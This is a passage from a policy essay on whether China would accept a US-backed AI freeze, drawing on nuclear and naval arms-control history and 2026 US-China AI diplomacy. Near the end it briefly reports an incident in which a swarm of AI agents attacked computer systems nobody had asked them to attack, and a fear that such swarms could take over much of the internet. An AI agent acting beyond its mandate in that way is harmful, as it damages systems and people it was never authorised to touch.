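If z is 10, c is 4 and there is no threat, each state must be paid 6 to give up the bomb. A threatened sanction of 2 lowers that payment to 4. A state could still take the payment and cheat, so the enforcers need a separate penalty for cheating after being paid. In this example, that penalty must be at least 8 if inspectors miss half of all cheating, but only 3.5 if they miss a fifth.

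In Verdier's account, enforcers treat states differently depending on what each demands in return for joining. A single treaty avoids many separate negotiations, but it gives every member the same terms, so some get more than they needed to join. The enforcers therefore do best to offer everyone a modest treaty, add private deals for states that need more, and punish the few that demand too much. Mexico joined on the treaty's terms. South Korea needed both pressure and reassurance. The United States threatened to stop supplying a reactor if Seoul bought a French plant that could produce bomb material, and promised to keep American troops in the country. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

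His statistics mostly fit this pattern. Among 157 countries, those in a long-running rivalry ratified the treaty at a 41% lower rate than similar countries without one. A superpower's promise of defense raised the rate by 71%. But that result excludes Latin American members of the Rio Pact, a defense treaty with the United States, which ratified more slowly than others for reasons Verdier could not readily explain.

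Verdier assumes that the enforcers act as one player, which leaves out the problem that Coe and Vaynman focus on. His formula still shows how a split between the enforcers would raise the price of compliance. If China supplied chips to a state that the United States was trying to punish, d would fall from 2 to 0 and the price would rise from 4 back to 6.

Something like this happened among the suppliers of nuclear technology. After India's nuclear test in 1974, they formed a group to control exports, but the United States, Canada and Australia soon fell out with France, West Germany and other European sellers. The group did not meet for thirteen years. Between 1977 and 1991, countries ratified the treaty at half the rate of the periods before and after. The split probably contributed, but the war in Afghanistan also distracted the superpowers, and the end of the Cold War removed other obstacles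 after 1991. The quarrel was between allies competing for sales, so even a sincere agreement between Washington and Beijing could run into trouble with their chip companies.

### What the Soviet Union got for its help

For the Soviet Union, the main attraction was keeping the bomb away from West Germany. In the early 1960s, the United States was promoting the Multilateral Force, a proposed NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and crews from several countries, and Moscow feared it would bring West Germany closer to nuclear weapons. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) describes the bargain the superpowers worked out between 1964 and 1966. Washington gave up the fleet, and Moscow stopped objecting to American bombs in allied countries as long as Americans controlled them.

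Leopoldo Nuti, a historian who contributed to the forum on Coe and Vaynman's article, thinks the article gives too little weight to this German question. He doubts that French and Chinese defiance caused the change of policy. He quotes a Soviet diplomat who said of the NPT, "The treaty is directed against the FRG", meaning West Germany. The diplomat thought an Indian or Pakistani bomb would not cause serious international tension, but a West German one could lead to a world war.

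Soviet enforcement followed the same priorities. Moscow resented India's criticism of the treaty in 1967 and 1968 because it might encourage West German resistance. When India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the Soviet Union did not criticize the test. West Germany had accepted the treaty by then, and a nuclear India could help balance China. Nuti sees similar American exceptions and concludes that both superpowers enforced nonproliferation when they had no more urgent goal. If China behaved the same way, it would be strict about Japanese AI and much more relaxed about an AI program in Pakistan.

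The Soviet Union gave up little for this protection. Its allies in Eastern Europe were already under its nuclear umbrella and, with the possible exception of Romania, did not seek the bomb. The United States had a harder job because it had to disappoint an important ally. China would be in a similar position to the Soviet Union if most third parties in AI were American partners, but it has no bloc of its own that it could restrain as easily.

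Nuti's other objection is that the Soviet Union's gradual progress toward strategic parity pushed the superpowers into cooperation. While the United States was safe from attack, it could share nuclear weapons with its allies to strengthen NATO. Once Soviet missiles could destroy American cities, every additional government with access to the bomb became a danger to Americans too.

The Soviet Union was still well behind by the usual measures. By common estimates, the United States had about 29,000 nuclear warheads in 1968 and the Soviet Union had a little over 9,000. In 1965, midway through the bargaining over NATO, the ratio was about five to one. The gap was much smaller in land-based missiles that could reach the other's territory. In late 1968 the Soviet Union had about 900 of these and the United States had 1,054.

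Soviet help therefore did not depend on equal numbers. The two countries had also cooperated when the gap was wider, creating the International Atomic Energy Agency in the 1950s and banning most nuclear tests in 1963. Their ability to do each other unacceptable damage was probably more important, and it mattered mainly because it changed American policy. Moscow had wanted to keep West Germany from getting the bomb all along, but Washington became willing to make the sacrifices this required only when it felt vulnerable itself. An American government that felt safe behind its AI lead would likewise have less reason to restrain its allies for China's benefit.

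The Soviet case is also easier than a freeze in one important respect, because the NPT did not limit the Soviet arsenal, which kept growing and passed the American one in total warheads in the late 1970s. Moscow could help keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons while it caught up with the United States. The early years of Plan A, when both powers would keep developing AI under a rising ceiling, are closer to that position than the MIRI draft, which would require China to police others and stop its own advance at the same time. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer, asked whether China would want to collude with the United States as the Soviet Union had, a question that Coe and Vaynman left open.

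### The May 2026 plan

The United States and China came closest to co-enforcement with a plan from their May 2026 summit in Beijing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful AI models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Anthropic's Mythos had recently exposed serious software flaws, and officials worried that criminals and terrorists would use it. Criminals and terrorists are easier targets than states, because both governments have reason to fear them and neither would have to confront a partner.

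But a strict rule against non-state actors obtaining powerful models would also prohibit publishing their weights. China would then bear most of the commercial cost, even though the rule didn't target any country's AI program.

Bessent said America's lead was the reason Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails, and he did not think there would be talks if China were ahead. In a transcript published in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, he described the Chinese as "substantially behind us". He also planned to put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the models and then spread them around the world. Under that plan, China would help enforce rules it had not written, and would lose one of the main benefits of being an enforcer. His view of the lead also fits poorly with the Soviet case. A lead might make Washington comfortable about talking, but the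 United States made concessions to Moscow as its advantage was shrinking.

China's announcement was more limited. On May 19, a Foreign Ministry spokesman confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Beijing presented the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington issued no parallel statement.

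Progress since then has been slow. Bessent had said meetings could begin within four to eight weeks. In July, Quartz (2026) reported that the two sides hoped to meet before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September but had not settled who would attend or what they would discuss. China wanted technical talks rather than political ones. Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that he doubted China was a trustworthy partner and thought a dialogue would probably involve theft of intellectual property.

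At the September summit, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff it, which incidents a government should report or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel would let one government warn the other about a dangerous model, but would not oblige either to stop a third party from using it.

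Bessent's remarks after another meeting that month suggest that the two sides remain far apart. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he called the American lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. Washington was asking China to help keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands while treating China's own models as part of the threat.

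## How states behind in nuclear and naval arms read treaties that capped them

The superpowers wanted the Non-Proliferation Treaty to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Those countries had to decide whether to sign a treaty that permanently gave them a lower status than five others. Some raised objections that a Chinese critic of an AI freeze could repeat almost unchanged, but nearly all eventually joined.

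### What the treaty takes and gives

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, in the official text published by UNODA, counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so. China was the last, with a first test in October 1964. India exploded a device in 1974, so it could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state and would have to give up its bombs.

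Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five recognized nuclear-weapon states may not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help nonnuclear-weapon states make them. All other members promise never to make or receive nuclear weapons, and must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all their nuclear material. The treaty doesn't require the five to accept inspections.

In return, Article IV confirms every member's right to civilian nuclear energy and requires those that can to share equipment, materials and knowledge. Article VI requires all members to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. It sets no deadline, and the treaty creates no body to judge whether members are doing so. So although a nonnuclear-weapon state breaks its promise by building a single bomb, a nuclear-weapon state can keep thousands for half a century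 and say it is still willing to negotiate.

These terms are hard to change. An amendment needs a majority of all members, including all of the five, so each of the five has a veto. Leaving is easier, because the treaty has the usual supreme-interests clause and requires only three months' notice.

### Objections from American allies

Some of the angriest early critics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were rich American allies that could have built a bomb themselves. West Germany had promised its allies in 1954 not to produce nuclear weapons, so the treaty added little to its obligations. Even so, the American embassy in Bonn described the debate there in February 1967 as "raging".

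In *Reasons for West German Opposition to the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, a secret memorandum to the American secretary of state, Hughes (1967) tried to work out which complaints mattered most. German politicians and industrialists feared that they would miss out on technology that the nuclear powers gained from weapons work, and that inspectors from communist countries would steal industrial secrets. But Hughes, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, thought these concerns did not explain the depth of feeling. Many West Germans believed that the treaty would make them second-class forever. Wilhelm Grewe, the ambassador to NATO, said it would "institutionalize inequality". His country had tolerated its inferiority in the hope that it was temporary, and would now have to accept it as formal and permanent.

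The West Germans mainly compared themselves with Britain and France. They could accept that the United States was far stronger, but they resented a fixed rank below countries of their own size. China has no such group of near equals in AI, so it would compare itself with the United States.

The Germans also disagreed about what Washington offered them. Some engineers then hoped to dig canals with nuclear explosions, and the United States offered to carry out such explosions for countries without the bomb. Foreign Minister Willy Brandt found the offer interesting, but Grewe saw it as more evidence of permanent inferiority, because West Germany would have to ask for something the nuclear powers could do themselves. The promise became Article V of the treaty, but no country ever received such an explosion. An offer of access to American AI models could divide Beijing in the same way.

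When supporters pointed out that West Germany had already renounced nuclear weapons, opponents replied that a limit accepted from allies was very different from one promised to the Soviet Union. *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (April 1967), an American background paper, identifies a practical concern behind this objection. The Germans were reluctant to give up access to nuclear arms permanently without some progress toward reunification, which Moscow opposed. They didn't plan to build a bomb, but the possibility that they could gave them some leverage in negotiations.

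Italy had similar complaints. According to *Italy's Nuclear Choices* (Nuti, 2011), Italian governments had accepted American nuclear missiles on their soil in the 1950s partly to gain standing in NATO. The Non-Proliferation Treaty closed that route to equality. When Italy's Supreme Defence Council met in February 1967, almost every minister was hostile to what Foreign Minister Amintore Fanfani called in his diary "unlimited discrimination" between states with and without the bomb. Fanfani thought Italy's president was ready to sponsor an Italian bomb, but more moderate ministers objected and the council dropped the idea. In a paper, the Foreign Ministry complained that the superpowers were negotiating as if their own obligations were at stake, when the treaty dealt only with other states' duties.

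Italy focused on the treaty's duration, because the 1967 draft had no end date. In Geneva that October, its delegate told the other negotiators that "it is not the lot of man to pledge eternity". The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Forty-First Meeting* (1967) contains his proposed amendment, under which the treaty would run for a fixed number of years and then renew automatically, except for members that had given six months' notice. The final text partly met this objection by providing for a conference after 25 years, at which a majority would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

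Both countries signed the NPT in 1969 and ratified it in 1975. The Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969* quotes an American diplomat who reported that not one of West Germany's fifty or sixty top politicians and officials supported the treaty. But many believed they had no real choice, because both superpowers and almost every other European state wanted West Germany to join. Brandt also argued that West Germany's policy of better relations with the East would not be credible if it stayed out. He became chancellor in October 1969, and his government signed the following month.

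### India's charge and the 1995 extension

India refused to join the treaty. Singh (1998), a senior adviser to India's prime minister, defended the country's May 1998 nuclear tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, an article in *Foreign Affairs*. He complained that the nuclear powers showed no sign of moving decisively toward disarmament. In his view, the treaty legitimized the nuclear weapons of the Security Council's five permanent members, including China, while those same countries lectured everyone else about disarmament. India wanted either a world without nuclear weapons or equal security for all. It had two nuclear-armed neighbors, Pakistan and China, and Singh asked why nuclear deterrence should work in the West but not in India. He was defending a decision his government had already made, but India had made similar complaints for thirty years.

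By then the members had given up their best chance to demand more. At the conference in 1995, they could have extended the treaty for a limited period and made the next extension depend on disarmament. Instead, on 11 May they extended it indefinitely, without a vote. *The Nonproliferation Complex* (2013), a critical essay on the institutions that promote the treaty, argues that this appeared to lock in the superiority of the nuclear powers. It suggests that Western research institutes favored the extension because their funding depended on the treaty's survival. Even if that is true, it does little to explain why more than 170 governments agreed to the extension.

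The governments got some promises in return. The conference agreed on a program that included completing a ban on all nuclear tests by 1996 and starting early talks on a treaty to stop the production of bomb material. Diplomats finished the test ban on time, but it has never entered into force, partly because the United States has not ratified it. The talks on bomb material have not begun.

*The Nonproliferation Complex* summarizes a defense of this inequality by the Harvard political scientist Joseph Nye. He thought it could be morally acceptable if the nuclear powers kept their weapons only for self-defense, took special care to avoid using them, respected other states' independence and came to rely on the weapons less. His main reason was that spreading the bomb more evenly, or trying to abolish it in the world as it was, would have raised everyone's risk of nuclear war. A supporter of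 an AI freeze could make the same case to China, but would have to persuade Beijing that the AI race was as dangerous as a world with dozens of nuclear powers.

### The 2026 Review Conference

The members still meet about every five years to review the treaty. The latest conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, like the previous two, in 2015 and 2022. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the final draft forward because he saw no consensus.

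The immediate obstacle to agreement at the 2026 NPT Review Conference was a dispute between the United States and Iran. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) cites diplomats who said the United States insisted on a sentence stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on IAEA-inspected nuclear sites.

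The dispute over disarmament would probably have outlasted an agreement on Iran. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states, including China, worked together to remove specific disarmament steps from the draft, which shrank from thirteen pages to eight. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists passages that were removed or weakened, including criticism of countries that were expanding their arsenals and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. Many nonnuclear-weapon states thought they had agreed to that principle in 1995, but they failed to get even a restatement of it.

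Observers disagree about how much this mattered. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes the deadlock to a single regional issue. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five nuclear-weapon states for resisting serious talks on disarmament. The conference produced no document because of the Iran issue, but the document would have offered the other members little anyway because of the five states' resistance.

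### Why nearly all states joined

Despite these complaints, the treaty has 191 members. Only 57 states had joined by the end of 1970, according to *The Next Fifty Years of Nuclear Proliferation* (Squassoni, 2021). President Kennedy warned in 1963 that as many as twenty-five more countries might get the bomb within a decade, but today nine countries in total have it.

Most members gave up very little, because they had no nuclear weapons program and no realistic prospect of one. In return, their neighbors promised not to build nuclear weapons either. Other members could have built a bomb but had a superpower to protect them. Perkovich and Choubey (2010), in *Nonproliferation's Contribution*, write that Taiwan stopped its weapons work under secret American pressure, after the United States had reaffirmed that it would defend the island. They attribute the decisions of Argentina, Brazil and South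 Africa to forgo nuclear weapons mostly to domestic politics, though they think American and Russian arms cuts after the Cold War helped.

Those cuts also made it easier for Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which had Soviet warheads on their territory, to join the Nonproliferation Treaty as nonnuclear-weapon states. In 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain assured Ukraine in writing that they would respect its borders. Russia broke that assurance when it seized Crimea in 2014 and again when it launched a full invasion in 2022, which gives other governments reason to doubt assurances offered in exchange for accepting a lasting disadvantage.

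Resentment has affected the treaty's operation more than its membership. North Korea is the only state that has announced its withdrawal. But when the IAEA sought wider inspection powers, Brazil, Egypt and South Africa resisted making them universal. Perkovich and Choubey argue that the three states resisted partly because they thought the nuclear powers had done too little to make the system fairer. Members of an unequal AI freeze could likewise stay in but refuse to update its rules, which would be a serious problem when cheaper training methods kept making the old rules obsolete.

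### How far the analogy fits China

China already has the technology that a freeze would limit, unlike nonnuclear-weapon states such as West Germany and Italy, which gave up a weapon they did not possess. It has frontier models, a large AI industry and its own chip designers, and under proposals such as MIRI's it could keep using its existing models. Its position would be closer to that of the smaller nuclear powers in 1968, when China had a few dozen warheads and the United States had about 29,000. But the treaty did not stop those countries from building more, whereas a freeze would require China to stop growing while it is second, which no recognized nuclear power has had to do under the treaty.

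China would also have much more authority under the MIRI draft than nonnuclear-weapon states have under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty gives no state an explicit right to enforce it. The IAEA can report violations to the Security Council, where each of the five nuclear-weapon states has a veto. Nonnuclear-weapon states are subject to this system but have little control over it. The MIRI draft would open American facilities to inspection as well as Chinese ones, and it would give China a permanent say in how the agreement treated everyone else.

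The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives Beijing reason to worry about promises of later equality. States without nuclear weapons began to comply at once, but the disarmament they expected in return depended on negotiations with no deadline. More than half a century later, all five nuclear powers recognized by the treaty still have their weapons. The American and Russian arsenals are far below their Cold War peaks, so the promise was not entirely empty, but the last treaty limiting them expired in February 2026. If Washington offered to let China catch up later, Chinese negotiators would have good reason to ask for a date, or for a rule that raised China's limit automatically.

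The MIRI draft sets harsher terms for leaving than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does. North Korea announced its withdrawal from that treaty in January 2003, kept its reactor and tested a bomb in 2006. The draft's terms would prevent a repeat, but a state that came to see the freeze as a trap could leave only by disarming.

The analogy works much better for third parties. A Brazilian or Indian government would face two states that had reached the frontier before a cutoff and then barred others from following. India would have the strongest grievance, having already missed the nuclear treaty's cutoff by seven years, and could direct the charge of apartheid at Beijing as well as Washington. The nuclear treaty's wide membership gives some reason to think most such states would join anyway if they had little to give up and got something useful in return. It is much weaker evidence that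 China would join, because the strongest objectors of the 1960s were allies that depended on American protection, and China depends on the United States for nothing comparable.

To see how an independent rival responds to a cap, it is more useful to look at states that faced one directly.

### The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it had about nine. That June the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous step in producing atomic energy, starting with uranium mining. Squassoni notes that Baruch was one of several Americans who wanted such a body to control all the materials and technology needed for a bomb. The authority would inspect every country, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to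 protect a violator from punishment. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. All countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and the details of control would follow.

The sequence mattered because either plan could fail partway through. If the American plan failed after inspections had begun, the United States would still have its bombs, and foreign inspectors would have mapped Soviet uranium deposits and industry. If the Soviet plan failed after three months, the United States would have lost its bombs but not its knowledge of how to make more, while the Soviet program would still be hidden. Each government wanted the other to take its risk first. An AI freeze has a similar problem. The MIRI draft would put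 China's large chip clusters under inspection within 120 days, while American companies kept the models they had already trained.

Moscow also distrusted the proposed authority because the United States and its friends had a comfortable majority in the United Nations and would probably have dominated the authority. Without a veto, the Soviet Union could not have protected itself. The MIRI draft avoids this objection by giving China a veto.

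The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan at the end of 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Soviet opposition kept the plan from taking effect, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Stalin probably wanted the bomb too much to accept even a fairer version of the Baruch Plan. He had ordered a crash program to build it in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan, and his spies had obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb. He could expect to end the American monopoly within a few years, and the plan would have stopped him shortly before he did. Its unfairness may have given him a good argument for a decision he had already made.

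### Japan and the Washington Naval Treaty

Japan accepted an openly unequal cap in the treaty it signed in Washington in February 1922. The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each of battleships and battlecruisers and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy accepted even lower caps.

Japan's navy had wanted seven-tenths of the American tonnage rather than six-tenths. Many officers of the time believed that a fleet's fighting power grew with the square of its size, because a larger fleet fires more shells and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. By that rule, a Japanese fleet with seven ships for every ten American ones would have 49% of American strength, while a fleet with six would have 36%.

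Article XIX of the Washington Naval Treaty compensated Japan by prohibiting new fortifications and naval bases on many Pacific islands. The United States could not build up Guam or the Philippines, and Britain could not build up Hong Kong. Some Japanese islands were also covered, but Japan gained more because the ban kept the American fleet's main bases thousands of miles away.

Planners at the time used a rule of thumb that a fleet lost about a tenth of its fighting value for every thousand miles it sailed from its base. Ten American ships sailing some 3,400 nautical miles from Hawaii to Japan would be worth about 6.6 on arrival, which by the square rule made them only about a fifth stronger than Japan's six. From a fortified base on Guam, some 1,350 miles away, they would be worth about 8.6 and have twice Japan's strength. The ban on bases therefore offset much of Japan's disadvantage under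 the ratio, at least if Japan meant to fight close to home.

Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, who led the delegation, also understood that Japan would fare worse without a treaty. In 1920 the United States made around fifty times as much steel as Japan and had an enormous fleet under construction. Japan was already spending close to a third of its national budget on its navy. An unrestricted race would probably have left it well below six-tenths. The cap would slow both countries, but the United States more. The American secretary of state had opened the conference by offering to scrap thirty American battleships and battlecruisers, built or under construction, so the stronger side was visibly giving up ships it could have used.

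Japan's acceptance was never unanimous, and it did not last. Katō Kanji, the delegation's chief naval adviser, bitterly opposed the ratio, and his supporters grew stronger in the navy. When the Japanese government accepted further limits at London in 1930, they accused it of overriding the military. A nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi later that year. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and began to demand full naval equality. Any member could end the treaty after 1936 by giving two years' notice, which Japan did in December 1934. The limits expired on 31 December 1936. By then Japan's navy had begun designing the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the treaty permitted.

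The treaty restrained an ambitious Japan for more than a decade and saved each side a great deal of money. But Japan's navy did not accept its inferior position, and once the civilians who had negotiated the treaty lost influence, the ratio became a symbol of national humiliation. A freeze lasting decades would have to survive several changes of leadership in both Beijing and Washington.

### Pakistan and the ban on new bomb material

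A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, known as fissile material. Since the 1990s, many governments have wanted a treaty to end its production for weapons. Negotiations would take place at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which acts only by consensus. In May 2009 its 65 members agreed on a program of work that included these negotiations. Pakistan then changed its position and has since refused to let the negotiations start.

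Pakistan objects that a ban on new production of fissile material would leave existing stocks untouched, and India's stock is larger. Outside estimates for 2025 put the two countries' arsenals at almost the same size, with about 180 Indian warheads and 170 Pakistani ones. But India also has several tonnes of plutonium from power reactors that it keeps outside international inspection. India says this plutonium is fuel for future reactors. The IAEA counts eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for one bomb, so each tonne could in principle supply 125. Pakistan has no comparable reserve and argues that the ban would freeze this difference, so it wants any treaty to cover existing material as well.

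India's 2008 exemption made Pakistan more suspicious. At Washington's urging, the main suppliers of nuclear technology agreed to trade with India even though it had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India could now import uranium for civilian reactors and save its own for weapons. Pakistan asked for similar treatment and did not get it. To Pakistan, the proposed ban looked like another rule from the governments that had just exempted its rival.

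Pakistan refused a limit, even though a fixed gap might have been better for it than open competition. India's economy is many times larger, and India could produce much more material if it chose to. By that reasoning, Pakistan should have welcomed a limit, as Japan did in 1922. But Pakistan was expanding its plutonium production, with new reactors at Khushab, and it relies on nuclear weapons to offset India's larger army. Refusing was also easy. Pakistan could stop the talks by withholding consent, and other nuclear-armed states that were not eager for a ban could let it take the blame.

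### What separated acceptance from refusal

The three cases differ in several ways at once:

| Trailing state | Prospects without a cap | What it would get | Inspection | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1946 | Its own bomb within a few years | American disarmament, at the end of the process | Throughout its territory | Refused |
| Japan, 1922 | A larger American lead | A ban on new American and British bases nearby, at once | None | Accepted, then left at the end of 1936 |
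| Pakistan, since 2009 | More bombs, but also a rival able to build more | No special compensation | At its nuclear plants | Refused |

The most important difference between Japan and the Soviet Union seems to be that, without a cap, Japan expected to fall further behind while the Soviet Union expected to catch up. China's prospects in AI look better over ten or twenty years than over the next one or two, so a short freeze would give it a choice like Japan's, and a freeze lasting decades would give it one like Stalin's. Pakistan complicates this explanation because it refused a cap even though its rival could expand more.

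The offers to Japan and the Soviet Union also differed in timing and usefulness. Japan's compensation took effect with the treaty and reduced the danger that the ratio created. It was also hard to take back secretly, because naval bases take years to build and are easy to see. The Soviet Union's reward depended on what the United States would do after the Soviet Union had opened its territory. Japan's lower limit still allowed a credible defense of its home waters. Similarly, China would be more likely to accept second place in AI if what it already had was enough to protect it.

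The Washington treaty is a less encouraging precedent than it first appears, because an AI freeze would be harder to verify. Governments could count battleships from a harbor wall, so Japan did not have to admit foreign inspectors. Data centers are large too, but an outsider can't tell from their size what kind of model is running inside, so an AI freeze would need inspections closer to those that Stalin rejected.

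These explanations are plausible, but three cases can't establish any of them. Suppose a factor has no effect and its presence in each case is as random as a coin toss. It would still have a one-in-eight chance of being present for the acceptance and absent for both refusals. There are already five candidate factors, namely prospects, compensation, inspection, what a state would lose by refusing, and the ease of leaving. If all five were random in this way, there would be about a 49% chance that at least one fit all three cases.

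All three cases are well known because their outcomes were dramatic, and treaties that a trailing state blocked in private before anyone proposed them are missing. Other cases could support a different conclusion. In 1935, for example, Germany agreed to keep its fleet at 35% of Britain's, a much less favorable ratio than Japan's. The limit was far above the size of Germany's existing fleet, so Germany could keep building for years without violating the agreement. Hitler renounced it in April 1939, before his navy had reached the limit.

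## How China has answered arms control and calls to slow AI

China was the weaker state in nuclear arms control for decades, so it has more than once faced the same choice as Japan and Pakistan. Its leaders denounced the first two major treaties as frauds, later joined one of them, and in 1996 signed a test ban that halted China's testing while it was far behind the United States. They have a record of responding to calls to slow AI only from a few months of 2026, and those calls came from company executives, not the American government.

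### The nuclear record

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty still allowed underground tests, which are harder for a beginner. China was about fourteen months from its first test, which it carried out in the atmosphere. Days before the signing, the Chinese government called the treaty "a big fraud to fool the people of the world". It accused the three powers of consolidating their nuclear monopoly and tying the hands of the countries they threatened. It proposed a world summit to abolish nuclear weapons.

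The suspicion was well founded. That July, President Kennedy had told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese nuclear program or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest, but in 1969 a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react if Moscow attacked China's nuclear sites. China has therefore been the third party whose nuclear program two leading powers considered stopping together.

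China also rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, called a nuclear fraud hatched by Washington and Moscow. Mao's government was hostile to both superpowers and objected to their deciding who could have the bomb. Fear of being held back can't explain the refusal, because the treaty would have recognized China as a nuclear-weapon state and would not have limited its arsenal.

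China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1992 and had to give up little to do so. It wanted to repair its standing after the Tiananmen killings of 1989, and France, the only other one of the five recognized nuclear powers still outside the treaty, had announced in 1991 that it would join.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 required much more of China and is the closest China has come to accepting a freeze. The United States had carried out 1,030 tests and China 45, and a permanent ban would preserve the American lead in testing experience. China finished a last series of tests in July 1996 and signed in September. During the negotiations it had demanded an exception for peaceful nuclear explosions, then settled for a review of the question after ten years. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty. Still, China agreed to give up an important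 way of developing its weapons while it was behind, apparently once it had the test results it most needed.

China has never accepted a limit on the number of its warheads. In 1982 it said it would join disarmament if the superpowers first stopped testing and building nuclear weapons and cut their arsenals by half. When they began to negotiate cuts of that size, Beijing stopped naming a figure and asked for "drastic" reductions. The first Trump administration pressed China to join talks with Russia. In July 2020 Fu Cong, head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, replied that China would take part the next day if the Americans cut their arsenal to China's level, but that he knew they would not.

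By common estimates, the United States then had about 5,800 warheads, including retired ones, and China had about 320, a ratio of eighteen to one. By 2025 the figures were about 5,200 and 600, less than nine to one. Fu's condition was a fair complaint about inequality, but refusing the talks also left China free to build up its arsenal and halve the ratio.

Western analysts often say that Chinese military writers see arms control as a struggle in which the strong protect their advantage. Chinese specialists do use the phrase *junkong douzheng* (军控斗争), "arms control struggle", but this is weak evidence because party writing also routinely refers to diplomatic struggle and the struggle against corruption. There is better evidence that China's leaders suspected the strong of using arms control to protect their advantage. In a speech in Geneva in March 1999, Jiang Zemin, who was China's president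 and chaired the commission that commands its armed forces, warned that disarmament should not become "a tool for stronger nations to control weaker ones" or a way for a few countries to improve their own weapons and gain superiority. Suspicion of unequal limits was therefore national policy and not peculiar to the army. But China had signed the test ban less than three years before the speech.

### The September essay

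On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

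Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance. This was a much weaker demand than a freeze. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting, and he hoped to gain an extra year or two for safety research.

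Amodei's plan was also openly unequal. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington to keep AI chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to stop smuggling and the use of data centers abroad. In the passage that drew most attention in China, quoted in People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), Amodei predicted that these measures, if done well, would slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years. He said in the same essay that worldwide pacing would need China's cooperation.

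The plan openly proposed to slow China first, by restricting its access to chips, and to ask for its help afterwards. The replies are therefore good evidence of how Beijing treats a slowdown combined with tighter export controls, but much weaker evidence of how it would treat a deal like MIRI's, under which China could expect to buy more American chips.

China was also responding to an essay that did not represent US government policy, so it could reject the idea without turning down an offer from Washington. The day after the essay appeared, President Trump played down the calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Forlini (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* that experts expected no deal on the pace of AI development at the coming summit and that neither leader seemed interested.

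### What the ministries and the newspapers said

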